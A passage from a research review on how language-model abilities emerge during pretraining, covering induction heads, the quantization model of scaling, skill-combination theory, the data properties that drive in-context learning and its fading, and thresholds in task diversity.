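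This is good evidence that the older models lacked little besides the pattern. But the older checkpoint was only 1,000 training steps earlier, so the experiment does not show how long the other necessary parts had been in place. In most of these tasks, the answer is also already in the prompt, so a model that attends to the right part of it has nearly solved the problem. Attention may be much less of a bottleneck in arithmetic, where the model has to compute something from what it finds.

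The timing also differed between prompts for the same task, so the average score over many prompts would probably rise more gradually than the score on any one prompt. For the copying task, the 16 most helpful heads for one prompt overlapped with those for another by 23% on average, compared with about 5% by chance.

### Why some patterns are hard to find

To see what makes an attention pattern hard to learn, Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial tasks for which they knew the right pattern. In one task, the input was 16 random bits, and each bit of the answer depended on whether the number of 1s among 3 particular input bits was odd. The model had to discover which 3 input bits determined each bit of the answer. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped, each time because the model had found the right inputs for one more bit of the answer.

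Models made almost no progress in 10,000 steps when the answer depended on 8 of the 16 bits. They had little trouble when it depended on only one bit or on all of them, so the hard part was finding the right bits, not doing the calculation. There are 12,870 ways to choose 8 bits out of 16, compared with 560 ways to choose 3. When the researchers nudged the attention heads toward the right pattern, the models learned even the 8-bit version in under 1,000 steps.

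Longer inputs also made learning harder. In a second task, each cell in a row depended on three neighboring cells in the previous row. Models learned this easily with short rows, but although the rule was equally simple with rows of 512 cells, they made no progress on these in 10,000 steps.

Adding heads helped in both tasks. At a fixed width, many small heads worked better than a few large ones on the bits task, but the cells task required heads of a certain size. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head has its own chance of learning a useful pattern, so a model with more heads is more likely to learn one. Adding layers, however, made the bits task harder.

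Architecture also mattered. MLP-Mixer, a network that learns fixed connections between positions instead of using attention, learned the bits task about ten times as fast as a transformer but did worse on the cells task. Mamba and several other alternatives did worse than transformers on both tasks.

If small models can use the right patterns but are slow to find them, developers could train a large model first and then copy its attention patterns into a small one. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* proposes this, but leaves open whether small models could use the patterns.

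### Abilities as separate units

If a model learns each ability suddenly, why does the loss fall so smoothly? In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) answer that the loss averages over a huge number of small jumps. They suppose that knowledge and skills come in separate units, called quanta, which a model either has or lacks. Models learn the most frequently useful units first, and the frequencies follow a power law:

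frequency of unit k ∝ 1/k^(1+α)

The loss still to be removed after learning n units is the sum over all the units not yet learned, which gives

remaining loss ∝ 1/n^α

If α is 0.4, learning ten times as many units removes 60% of the remaining loss. If every unit takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size, and the formula becomes the A/N^a term of the scaling law, with a equal to α.

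Michaud and colleagues first tried this on 500 artificial subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned each subtask suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built the structure the theory assumes into the data.

The results from language models are less clear. The loss on a few tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. This fits the theory if most tokens depend on several units, but that assumption also makes the theory harder to refute. To look for the units, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those with similar gradients. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. The groups' sizes fell off with an exponent of 1.24, with a margin of error of at least 0.2.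 The predicted exponent was 1.08, based on an exponent of 0.083 for loss against model size, from a fit that apparently has no floor like L0. Besiroglu and colleagues' exponent of 0.348 would predict 1.35, which is also within that margin, so this test is very weak.

If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a unit, the theory predicts that the exponent for data is α/(1+α). With α at 0.348, that is 0.26, but Besiroglu and colleagues' fit gives 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory also usually predicts too slow an improvement with training steps. The paper's alternative, the Domino model, predicts equal exponents for model size and training steps. That is closer to published results, though this model also fails for some values of α.

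Other researchers have kept the units but changed what determines how many a model learns, or in what order. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), model size and the amount of unique text jointly limit the number of units, which would explain why a larger model helps less when text is scarce. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) argue in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* that the order depends on each unit's frequency divided by its difficulty, and that difficulty depends on what the model already knows. For example, computing x⁸ directly is hard, but a network that has learned to square a number can compute it by squaring three times.

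Minniti and colleagues found that, among 64 equally difficult artificial tasks, networks learned the more frequent ones earlier (a rank correlation of −0.80 between a task's frequency and the time at which it was learned). Some of their other tasks built on simpler ones. When the simple and complex versions were about equally common, networks learned the simple ones first. When the complex versions were five times as common, networks mostly learned those first, apparently without building on the simple ones. The mix of data can therefore determine whether a network builds on earlier skills or learns a shortcut.

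Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that skills in real models are related. They followed 91 small tasks through pretraining and could predict the learning curve of a chained task fairly well from the curves of tasks that the model represents in a similar way. They didn't need to test the chained task during training. The predictions explained 68 to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. A theory that treats skills as independent units gives no reason to expect one task's learning curve to be predictable from others in this way.

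### Combinations of skills

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) focus on combinations of skills. They assume that understanding any passage takes several skills, drawn at random from a long list. A sentence with an ambiguous "they", for instance, may require knowledge of grammar, of cause and effect, and of city councils. They also assume that a model's misunderstandings closely track its excess loss, the part above L0. They define a model's competence at a skill as its success rate on passages that need that skill, so competence is a matter of degree.

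The main result is a guarantee about combinations:

guaranteed competence at sets of k skills, with excess loss δ/k = guaranteed competence at single skills, with excess loss δ

The proof joins passages together. Suppose a model misunderstands 10% of passages, and further training reduces this to 5%. Two passages joined at random then contain a misunderstanding about 10% of the time, so the model is about as reliable on pairs of passages as it used to be on single ones. If each passage requires eight skills, the theorem guarantees at the 10% level that at least 80% of skills fail no more than about 31% of the time. At the 5% level, the same calculation gives this guarantee for pairs of skills.

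Ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data roughly halve the excess loss. If a model is good at single skills, scaling it up this way once should therefore make it good at pairs, twice at sets of four, and three times at sets of eight. Arora and Goyal give an example with 10,000 skills and a model that handles single skills well after training on 10 billion tokens. A larger model trained on 10 trillion tokens should handle most sets of eight. There are about 2.5 × 10²⁷ such sets, so its training data can't have included more than a tiny share of them.

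This would explain how a model acquires abilities that never appear in its training text. But the theory assumes the scaling law and does not explain how the model learns the skills during training. The proof also has a gap when applied to distant abilities. The two skills in a pair can come from different passages, so it seems to guarantee only that the model gets both right, which is easier than using them together.

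Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested skill combination more directly with *Skill-Mix*. They pick k skills at random from a list and ask a model to write a short text that shows all of them. A list of 100 skills has about 75 million sets of five, so most sets are unlikely to have appeared together in training. GPT-4 did reasonably well when k was five, and Yu and colleagues conclude that it was combining skills in ways it had not seen. The result fits the theory, but GPT-4 had also gone through post-training, and writing such a text is a different task from understanding one.

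A related theory predicts sudden jumps in ability. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) treats skills as points in a network, with random links between those that the model can combine. In a large random network, if points have fewer than one link each on average, even the largest connected group contains only a tiny share of them. At an average of 1.5 links, that group contains about 58% of the points, and at 2 links about 80%. A task that needs many connected skills would therefore become possible quite suddenly, while one that mixes easy and hard parts would improve more gradually.

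### How well the accounts fit together

Frequency plays a role in several of these accounts. Arora and Goyal's calculation also implies that combinations of common skills emerge sooner than combinations of rare ones. But frequency can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia models of the same size learned the same task at very different times.

Huang and colleagues attribute larger models' advantage to room for rare tasks and less forgetting, while Baherwani and colleagues attribute it to more chances to find the right attention pattern. Huang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model retained the comparison task better than the 300-million-parameter one, although both had 16 heads per layer, so the number of heads does not explain that difference. Both mechanisms may operate in the same model, since a head that needs many examples to learn a pattern would also have to retain its partial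 progress between them.

Whether an ability is discrete or a matter of degree may depend on how finely researchers measure it. In Huang and colleagues' theory, a network learns a task one feature at a time, so performance on a task with many features would improve in small steps. Averaging results over prompts that a model learns at different times also makes improvement look gradual.

For abilities far from the training objective, the most important disagreement is about reusing skills learned from other text. The planted tasks used arbitrary values for random words, so a model could learn them only from the planted examples. An ability like inferring beliefs seems to reuse a more general skill, tracking which information is out of date, that a model can learn from many kinds of text. Such an ability could be rare in the training text and still not need a very large model, because most of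 its parts are common. The planted tasks may therefore overstate how large a model must be to learn a rare ability.

All of these experiments used models far smaller than frontier models. The planted-task experiments used models with up to 4 billion parameters, the patching experiments used models with up to 410 million, and Michaud and colleagues looked for units in a model with about 19 million parameters, excluding the parameters that encode its vocabulary. Most of the tasks were also simple, and copying a string is close to the training objective. Liu and colleagues followed multistep arithmetic and some harder reasoning tasks, but they recorded when models began to pass them, not which internal changes made this possible. Huang and colleagues did not test models trained on far more text per parameter, which is how developers now train many small models.

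## What patterns in text teach a model to learn from its prompt?

Researchers have traced the origins of in-context learning more closely than those of any other ability far from the training objective, partly because even tiny models can acquire it. Its origins are puzzling because hardly any web page looks like a prompt with ten worked examples and a question, and a model can predict a lot of text from what its parameters already store. The most likely explanation is that things the parameters store little about often appear in text and then reappear a few lines later.

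### Clusters, rare items and changing meanings

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) used handwritten characters instead of words so that they could control every statistic of the training data. They had 1,623 characters from various alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. A training sequence consisted of eight images, each followed by its label (a number), and then a ninth image, the query. A 12-layer transformer had to predict the query's label. In the basic setup, each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorize the labels (in-weights learning). If the query's character had appeared earlier in the sequence, the model could also copy the label from there (in-context learning).

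Two tests distinguished these strategies. In one, the sequence showed two characters the model had never seen, four times each, and the researchers randomly labeled one 0 and the other 1 in each sequence. The model could learn the right label only from the sequence, and guessing would give 50% accuracy. In the other test, the labels were the same as in training, but the query's character was not among the eight in the sequence, so the model had to rely on what it remembered from training.

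The researchers then varied the training data. In clustered sequences, the query's character appeared three times among the eight. Another character also appeared three times, so picking the most common label would not work. The larger the share of clustered sequences, the better the model learned in context and the less it memorized. Words cluster in much the same way, a property called burstiness. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) gives the word "burstiness" as an example, since it appears several times in that paper and never in most others.

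To learn in context, the model needed a large number of characters as well as clustering. With 90% of sequences clustered, going from 100 characters to 1,600 improved in-context learning and reduced memorization. Rotating and mirroring the images produced 12,800 characters and a further improvement. Some characters look the same when rotated, though, so part of that gain may come from one image having several labels.

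The researchers did promote in-context learning when they deliberately gave each character several possible labels and picked one for each sequence, much as "bank" usually keeps one meaning within an article but not across articles. More variation in the drawings of each character also favored in-context learning. This surprised Chan and colleagues because the variation makes the task harder, but it made memorizing even harder.

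Up to this point the models did one or the other, whereas language models clearly do both. What allowed the two to coexist was a skewed distribution, in which a few characters are very common and most are rare:

frequency of the character with rank r ∝ 1/r^α

When α is 0, all characters are equally common, and the model learned only in context. When α is 1 and there are 12,800 characters, the ten most common account for about 29% of all appearances and the rarer half for about 7%. At this setting, the model memorized the ten most common characters and could still learn new ones from the sequence. At higher values of α, it lost the ability to learn in context. When α is 3, three characters make up 97% of the data, so the model rarely needs the sequence to identify a character. Word frequencies in natural languages follow the same formula with an α of about 1. Chan and colleagues call the match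 a coincidence and warn that the best α may depend on how the model is trained.

A long tail of rare items may help a model select the right task when the prompt differs from its training data, but it may also hurt generalization, especially when data are scarce. Azizian and Hasan (2025) argue for both effects from theory and experiments in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*

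### How an induction head works

Experiments with labeled images can't show what a language model does with a sentence. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked inside language models and proposed a mechanism made of two attention heads. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and now reaches "Mrs" again. Treating each word as one token:

1. A head in an early layer copies information about each token into the token after it. The list of numbers for "Dursley" now records that "Mrs" came before it.
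2. At the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer searches for a token that followed an earlier "Mrs". It gives most of its weight to "Dursley".
3. That head, the induction head, copies what it found and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next.

In general, when A is followed by B and A later appears again, the pair of heads predicts B. This works even for random tokens that never occurred together in training, so the heads aren't just recalling memorized common phrases. The rule can also lead to wrong predictions. After models acquired induction heads, they got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" in the opening of *Harry Potter*, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

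Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th, to see how much the extra context helps. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a bump there. One-layer models, which can't pass information from one head to the next, showed none of these changes.

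The researchers changed the design so that a head could match on the preceding token without step 1. One-layer models then learned in context, and deeper ones did so earlier. When the researchers removed induction heads from small models made only of attention layers, nearly all the in-context learning disappeared. For large models, their only evidence was the coincidence in timing, and they say that some other change at the same moment could explain it.

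The text statistics behind induction heads are fairly simple. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two things matter most: how often pairs of neighboring tokens recur within the context, and how reliably the first token of a pair predicts the second. Models that saw only 16 tokens at a time never formed induction heads. Neither did models for which the researchers had selected text so that only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair. The onset followed a formula:

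training tokens needed ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

B is the number of passages the model processes before each parameter update, and C is the length of a passage in tokens. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 46 million tokens, and with 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, about 820 million. Model size made no significant difference across the range from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, so this part of in-context learning doesn't need a large model.

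### Copying compared with learning a task

The right completion for the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" is "Cairo", which the model can't copy because it isn't in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might also match loosely, finding earlier text similar to the current text and predicting something similar to what followed it. Feucht, Todd and colleagues found some support for this in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025). They identified heads that copy whole words and their meanings, and that matter for translating words. When they disabled the ordinary induction heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly.

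But the comparison between the 50th and 500th tokens may mostly measure copying. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, whose output represents the task that the examples demonstrate. To find function vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, then inserted the average while the model processed prompts whose example answers had been shuffled so that they no longer demonstrated the task. If the model then gave the right answer, the head's output represented the task.

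Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and found that removing function vector heads clearly reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples in the prompt. Removing induction heads also reduced accuracy, but mainly because some heads are of both types. When they kept those heads, removing the other induction heads from models with over a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models. Many function vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training, and none had changed in the other direction, so Yin and Steinhardt speculate that learning to copy helps models develop the ability to learn tasks.

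A controlled pretraining experiment gives reason to doubt this. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same text. For one model, they excluded from the loss every token that completed a repeated pair, 31.7% of all tokens. Training therefore didn't reward this model's copying, and its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the other model's. Excluding the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying during the 5,000 steps they checked.

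They then gave both models 34 tasks that called for producing an answer, not copying one, with five examples each.

| Training | Ordinary prompts (% correct) | Answer never among the examples (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 20.6 | 15.1 |
| No reward for copying | 19.5 | 22.1 |

The model without the reward did about as well on ordinary prompts, and better when the right answer was not among the examples. On three sentence-classification tasks, the ordinary model fell from 39.2% to 4.7% in this stricter test, so much of its apparent skill was copying labels. The model without the reward also acquired these abilities at about the same time as the ordinary model, without any sudden jump. It still formed one strong induction head, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, so a weaker version of the stepping-stone idea could still be true. Scores were low on many tasks, especially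 translation, and larger models may behave differently.

Adding repeated text to the training data does little to help a model learn from its prompt. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) mixed repeated strings of random tokens into the pretraining text of models with up to a billion parameters. Induction heads became more active, but scores on tasks with examples in the prompt did not consistently improve. Among the billion-parameter models, the one trained only on natural text did best on simple tasks such as picking out or capitalizing words.

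### Parallel phrases in real text

Text that repeats a pattern in different words may teach a model to learn tasks from its prompt, much as exact repetition may teach it to copy. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposes parallel structures, which are pairs of phrases in the same stretch of text that follow a similar template. Each pair works a little like two examples of one task. A medical article might mention "mortality rates again in 2015" and, some lines later, "infant mortality in 2013". Other pairs share a sentence structure, a layout or a kind of fact, such as basketball players followed by their positions.

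To detect such pairs, Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model for one step on earlier phrases and checked whether it then predicted a later phrase better. If it did, the phrases probably shared a pattern. They replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one and continued pretraining four GPT-2 models, with 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters, on the altered text. For comparison, they altered the same number of tokens chosen in other ways. They tested the models on nine tasks, including changing a verb's tense and recognizing palindromes, with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt.

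| Tokens replaced | Loss of in-context accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 1.5% |
| Dependent on distant text, but not in parallel phrases | 17.5% |
| In parallel phrases, except repeated token pairs | 37.9% |
| In parallel phrases of all kinds | 51.1% |

The figures are relative to a model that continued training on unaltered text, and they count only accuracy above chance. Training without parallel phrases specifically made the models worse at learning from the prompt, but they could still do the tasks. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on 128 examples per task, those that had trained without parallel phrases did as well as those that had trained with random replacements.

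This is the most direct evidence that a pattern in real text supports in-context learning, but the 51% figure may overstate the pattern's importance. Putting random tokens at the end of parallel phrases removes the pattern and also trains the model to expect patterns to break off. Chen and colleagues chose random tokens partly to make the models unlearn what they already knew. In-context learning also fell less in the two larger models, by 37 to 38%, than in the next smaller one, by 52%. Nobody trained a model from scratch on text without parallel phrases.

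Şahin and colleagues used a gentler method that left the text intact and only excluded exact repeats from the loss. Loosely parallel phrases still counted, which may be why their model could learn tasks without being good at copying. Together, the experiments suggest that varied repetition teaches more than exact repetition. The number of different tasks the patterns represent probably matters too.

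### Does it take a transformer?

Chan and colleagues also trained two kinds of recurrent network on data that had produced strong in-context learning in transformers. A recurrent network reads one item at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. Neither kind did better than chance on new characters, even with the same number of layers and parameters as the transformers and a wide search over training settings. Transformers also failed when the data lacked clusters or had too few characters, so the architecture alone was not enough.

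Newer recurrent designs called state-space models, such as Mamba, learn what to keep in the summary and what to discard. Mamba predicts text about as well as transformers do, according to *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026), but it still has to compress everything it has read into a fixed-size memory. Suppose a prompt lists 500 names with phone numbers and then asks for one of the numbers. Attention can compare the requested name with all 500 entries, whereas a recurrent model must have stored the right number before it reads the request.

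Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, worked out mathematically when this matters. Their models had to infer a hidden linear rule from a sequence of noisy examples, predicting each answer in turn. When each answer came with its own input, the best one-layer state-space model accumulated less error than the best single layer of simplified attention. When the relevant input was at a known earlier position, state-space models did equally well with less memory. But when a model had to find the relevant input by its content, state-space models needed to be exponentially wider than transformers to keep errors comparably low. Experiments with Mamba-2 and a transformer like Meta's LLaMA were consistent with these results.

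In-context learning in the broad sense therefore doesn't require a transformer. But induction heads, and the label copying in Chan and colleagues' task, depend on finding something by its content. Attention is better at this, as Baherwani and colleagues' results with Mamba also suggest. The failure of the older recurrent networks is weak evidence about large modern ones, which have more memory and use it better.

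### An ability that can fade

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) extended training in the same setting to as many as 50 million steps. In-context learning rose, peaked and then gradually disappeared as the model began relying on memorized labels, although looking back at earlier examples would still have solved every training sequence. The training loss kept falling throughout. This is further evidence against Nolfi's claim about the prediction error, because a general skill was replaced by a narrower one.

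Deeper models did not keep the ability to learn from the prompt for longer, but more characters slowed its decline and a moderately skewed distribution postponed it. The researchers suggest that memorizing eventually replaces it because attention always puts some weight on the wrong items, which leaves a small error that a memorized label can remove. They also think the two strategies compete for space in the lists of numbers that pass between layers, since the decline was slower in models with longer lists. A penalty on large parameters seemed to stop the decline for as long as they trained the models. It helped when applied to the layers that probably store facts, but not when applied only to attention.

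*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examined a two-layer model and found that competition only partly explains the loss of in-context learning. A hybrid strategy replaced it, in which the model used its memory to identify the query's label but needed that label to appear in the prompt so it could copy it. When the researchers swapped the labels of two familiar characters, the model followed the prompt early in training and its memory later.

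Both strategies used the same second layer, and only the first layer changed its role. As a result, the model struggled to learn in context when the labels changed with every sequence, which made memorizing useless. It learned quickly once the researchers gave it a second layer from a model that had been able to memorize. In-context learning seems to have appeared early because it was close to the path the model took toward the hybrid strategy.

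The ability lasted when the query was an exact copy of an image in the sequence, rather than another person's drawing of the same character. With an exact match, a model can find the answer in its prompt as accurately as it can recall it from training. Exact matches are common in text, where nearly a third of the tokens in Şahin and colleagues' data completed a pair that had already occurred. Text also has a huge vocabulary, many rare words and a steady supply of new names that no model has memorized. These properties may explain why nobody had documented such fading in a large language model when the 2023 experiments appeared. If the ability began to fade in a small model after very long training, the fading would not be visible in the loss curve.

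## Does variety in the training data matter more than its amount?

A model can learn from its prompt by recognizing which of its training tasks the prompt contains, but this doesn't help with a task it has never seen. Whether the model also learns a more general method seems to depend on how many different tasks it trained on.

Researchers use "more data" to mean more tokens, more tasks or a wider range of subjects. A million problems that all multiply by 7 contain many tokens but only one task. Problems that multiply by every number up to 1,000 contain many more tasks, though the subject is still arithmetic. Replacing half of them with recipes and court rulings widens the range of subjects. In web text, all three usually increase together, so the clearest experiments use artificial data.

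### A threshold in the number of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression. Each task was a set of eight coefficients. Each input was a list of eight numbers, and its answer was the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by its coefficient, plus random noise. A training sequence gave 16 inputs with their answers, all from one task, and the model had to predict each answer from the examples before it. Each model trained on a fixed set of tasks with randomly drawn coefficients. In the main comparison, every model saw 128 million sequences, so only the number of tasks differed.

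A model can solve such sequences in two ways. It can find the task in the stock that best fits the examples and answer accordingly. Or it can use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the coefficients from the examples alone and pulls the estimates slightly toward zero, since small coefficients are more common than large ones.

With a single input, a task is just a slope, and the two methods are easy to compare. Choosing among known slopes gives each one a share of the prediction:

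share of a known slope ∝ exp(−sum of squared errors / (2 × noise variance))

Ridge regression calculates a slope directly:

slope = sum of (input × answer) / (sum of squared inputs + noise variance)

Suppose the training tasks have only two slopes, 1 and 3, and the noise variance is 0.25, as in the experiment. A prompt pairs the input 1 with 2.5 and the input 2 with 5, which fits a new slope of 2.5. The squared errors add up to 11.25 for slope 1 and 1.25 for slope 3, so slope 3 gets nearly all the weight when the two are averaged by fit. Ridge regression estimates a slope of 12.5/5.25, or about 2.38. For the input 4, the weighted average predicts about 12 and ridge regression about 9.5, while the new slope gives 10.

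| Task in the prompt | Choosing among known slopes | Ridge regression | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New (slope 2.5) | 12.0 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Known (slope 3) | 12.0 | 11.4 | 12 |

Choosing works better on known tasks, while ridge regression does better on new ones. With more examples, the ridge estimate would get closer to 2.5, but choosing would still give 3.

When trained on up to about 64 tasks, Raventós and colleagues' models behaved as if they were choosing among those tasks, and they did badly on new ones. With more tasks, their behavior gradually moved toward ridge regression. Training on more sequences without adding tasks made the models less like ridge regression when there were 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, but more like it when there were 32,768 or more. More data therefore helped with new tasks only if the training data already included enough different tasks.

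The models above this threshold had seen each task up to about 4,000 times, and they could have lowered their training loss further by choosing among the tasks they had seen. Their more general skill came with a higher prediction error, which Nolfi's first factor doesn't allow for. Too little training doesn't seem to explain the higher error, since a smaller model's threshold stayed between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks even when the model was trained four times as long.

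The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, from about 16,000 tasks with 8 inputs to about 66,000 with 32. This is slow compared with the growth in possible combinations of coefficients. If ten values cover the range of one coefficient, covering all combinations takes 100 million tasks for 8 coefficients and 10³² for 32. The models needed far fewer tasks than it would take for the training data to include a close match for every new task.

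### Why a model switches methods

*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025) derives a transition of this kind for one simplified attention layer. With long prompts and plenty of training data, the gap between the layer's error on new tasks and on familiar ones shrinks steadily as tasks are added, and reaches zero when there are as many tasks as inputs. To use the general method, the layer only has to learn how the coefficients vary overall. A number of tasks proportional to the number of inputs is enough for that, while a pure memorizer would need exponentially many.

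For eight inputs, this theory puts the transition at 8 tasks, while Raventós and colleagues measured a threshold above 16,000. The first number marks when the gap closes, and the second marks when further training stops favoring memorization. The simplified layer also can't represent the memorizing solution exactly, so training never moves it away from the general one for long. A full transformer can represent both, so a theory of its behavior has to explain which one training produces.

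Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off between fit and complexity. They treat a model's predictions as a weighted average of the memorizing and general solutions, with weights that depend on

preference for memorizing = c × N^(1−α) × (loss saved by memorizing) − (extra complexity of memorizing)

N is the number of training steps, and c and α are constants. The researchers estimated each solution's complexity by compressing the code and data it needs. The ridge formula stays the same length regardless of the number of tasks, but a memorizer has to store every task.

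Early in training N is small, so the simpler solution wins. As N grows, the memorizing solution's better fit counts for more and eventually outweighs its complexity. Adding tasks delays this switch. For example, if doubling the number of tasks doubled the extra complexity and halved the reduction in loss, the switch would come after more than four times as many steps. With three fitted constants, the theory explained an average of 97% of the variation in the regression models' predictions, and it worked well for a classification task and for guessing the contents of urns. Wider networks memorized more, as if the penalty for complexity were smaller.

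Wurgaft and colleagues dispute one of Raventós and colleagues' conclusions. In their urn experiments, models trained on many tasks still drifted slowly toward memorizing, so the threshold may partly depend on when training stopped. They add, though, that the drift could take forever if memorizing and generalizing lead to nearly the same predictions.

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, calculate when each solution should appear, without fitting any constants. Their training documents are random strings of words. Each document has one topic, which is simply a list of how probable each word is. A model that has learned all the topics can work out which one a document belongs to. A model that hasn't can count the words so far:

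probability of a word = (times it has appeared + 1) / (words read + vocabulary size)

With a vocabulary of 32 words, a word that has appeared 19 times among the first 68 words gets a probability of 20/100, or 20%. This rule works equally well for topics the model has never seen.

The amount of text a model needs to learn the counting rule depends on the vocabulary and the length of the documents, but not on the number of topics. Learning the topics themselves takes more text when there are more of them. It begins when the number of training tokens exceeds the number of probabilities that define the topics, which is roughly the number of topics times the vocabulary size, or about 16,000 tokens for 512 topics and 32 words. With many topics, the model therefore learns the general counting rule first and later replaces it with one specialized to the training topics. Small transformers closely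 followed both predictions. With few topics, they specialized immediately and did worse on new topics than if they had given every word the same probability.

Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that in-context learning must fade as the training text grows, unless something limits the model's parameters or training. If so, the fading that Singh and colleagues observed would be a general rule. But they assume a fixed number of topics. In a real corpus, the number of topics probably grows with the number of tokens, so the model may never specialize in all of them.

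### When more tasks do not help

In these experiments, the new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the distributions differ. Suppose a model is trained to predict house prices in cities where size matters most, then tested on a city where age matters most. More training tasks may make it worse, because they further train it to give age little weight. In the researchers' theory, more tasks reduced the error when training and test tasks varied in similar ways, but could increase it when they did not. Larger mismatches, by their measure, almost always went with larger errors in a two-layer transformer (a rank correlation of 0.99).

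However, when there were few training tasks, concentrating them on the most important directions of variation gave a lower error than drawing them from the test distribution, because the model learned a few directions well instead of many poorly.

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, show how a model can handle a kind of task it never trained on. Suppose half of the training tasks depend only on the first of three inputs, and the other half only on the second. They prove that, with long enough prompts, a simplified attention layer can then solve tasks that combine the first two inputs in any proportion, although no training task combined them. But it can't learn to use the third input, however many examples the prompt gives. The error grows with the square of the sine of the angle between the new task and the training tasks, so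 a task 30 degrees away has a quarter of the maximum error. A GPT-2-style transformer behaved similarly.

Kwon and colleagues point out that "task diversity" can mean many tasks of one kind or several different kinds of task, and that results about one may not hold for the other. Training on several kinds of task can speed up learning. In their analysis, a model first learns what the kinds have in common, which it can learn from every example, and then quickly learns the rest. If the kinds have nothing in common, mixing them doesn't speed up learning.

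### From regression to text

The regression threshold is hard to apply to language because nobody knows how to count the tasks in a body of text, as Raventós and colleagues acknowledge. Their tasks were also equally common and all had the same form, whereas tasks in text overlap, share parts and differ enormously in frequency. The figure of 16,000 to 33,000 tasks is therefore no guide to how many a language model needs. In language models too, extra data may teach either a general method or a better memory for known tasks, depending partly on how varied the data is.

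Experiments on artificial sequences closer to text give some support to the idea that variety matters more. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained models with GPT-2 Small's settings on abstract rules and concluded that diverse data drives the formation of attention heads that represent a token's role rather than the token itself. The tests varied the vocabulary, the number of rules and how consistently a token played one role. They also varied the number of training examples, from 200 to 200,000, so "diversity" here includes the amount of data.

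In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) separated variety from amount more cleanly. They inserted 100 artificial facts, each a pair of tokens, into ten kinds of background text. Each fact appeared in one to nine of these kinds during training. They then tested whether a small transformer could recall it in the others. Every model eventually recalled all the facts in the kinds of text where it had seen them. But for some types of background, models that had seen each fact in very few kinds of text never learned to recall it in new ones, however long they trained.

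Models also learned facts more slowly when those facts appeared in more contexts. An intermediate level of variety was therefore best for short training, and high variety was best only with longer training. A model may need more training to benefit from more varied data, which is a good reason not to treat amount and variety as competing factors.

The cleanest comparison on real data used numerical data rather than text. *A foundation model of numerical intelligence with cross-disciplinary generalization* (2026) trained models of the same size, with the same total computation, on data from 1 to 20 sources. Models trained on a single source did poorly on data from elsewhere. Adding sources improved results even in disciplines absent from the training data, with little loss on the original sources.

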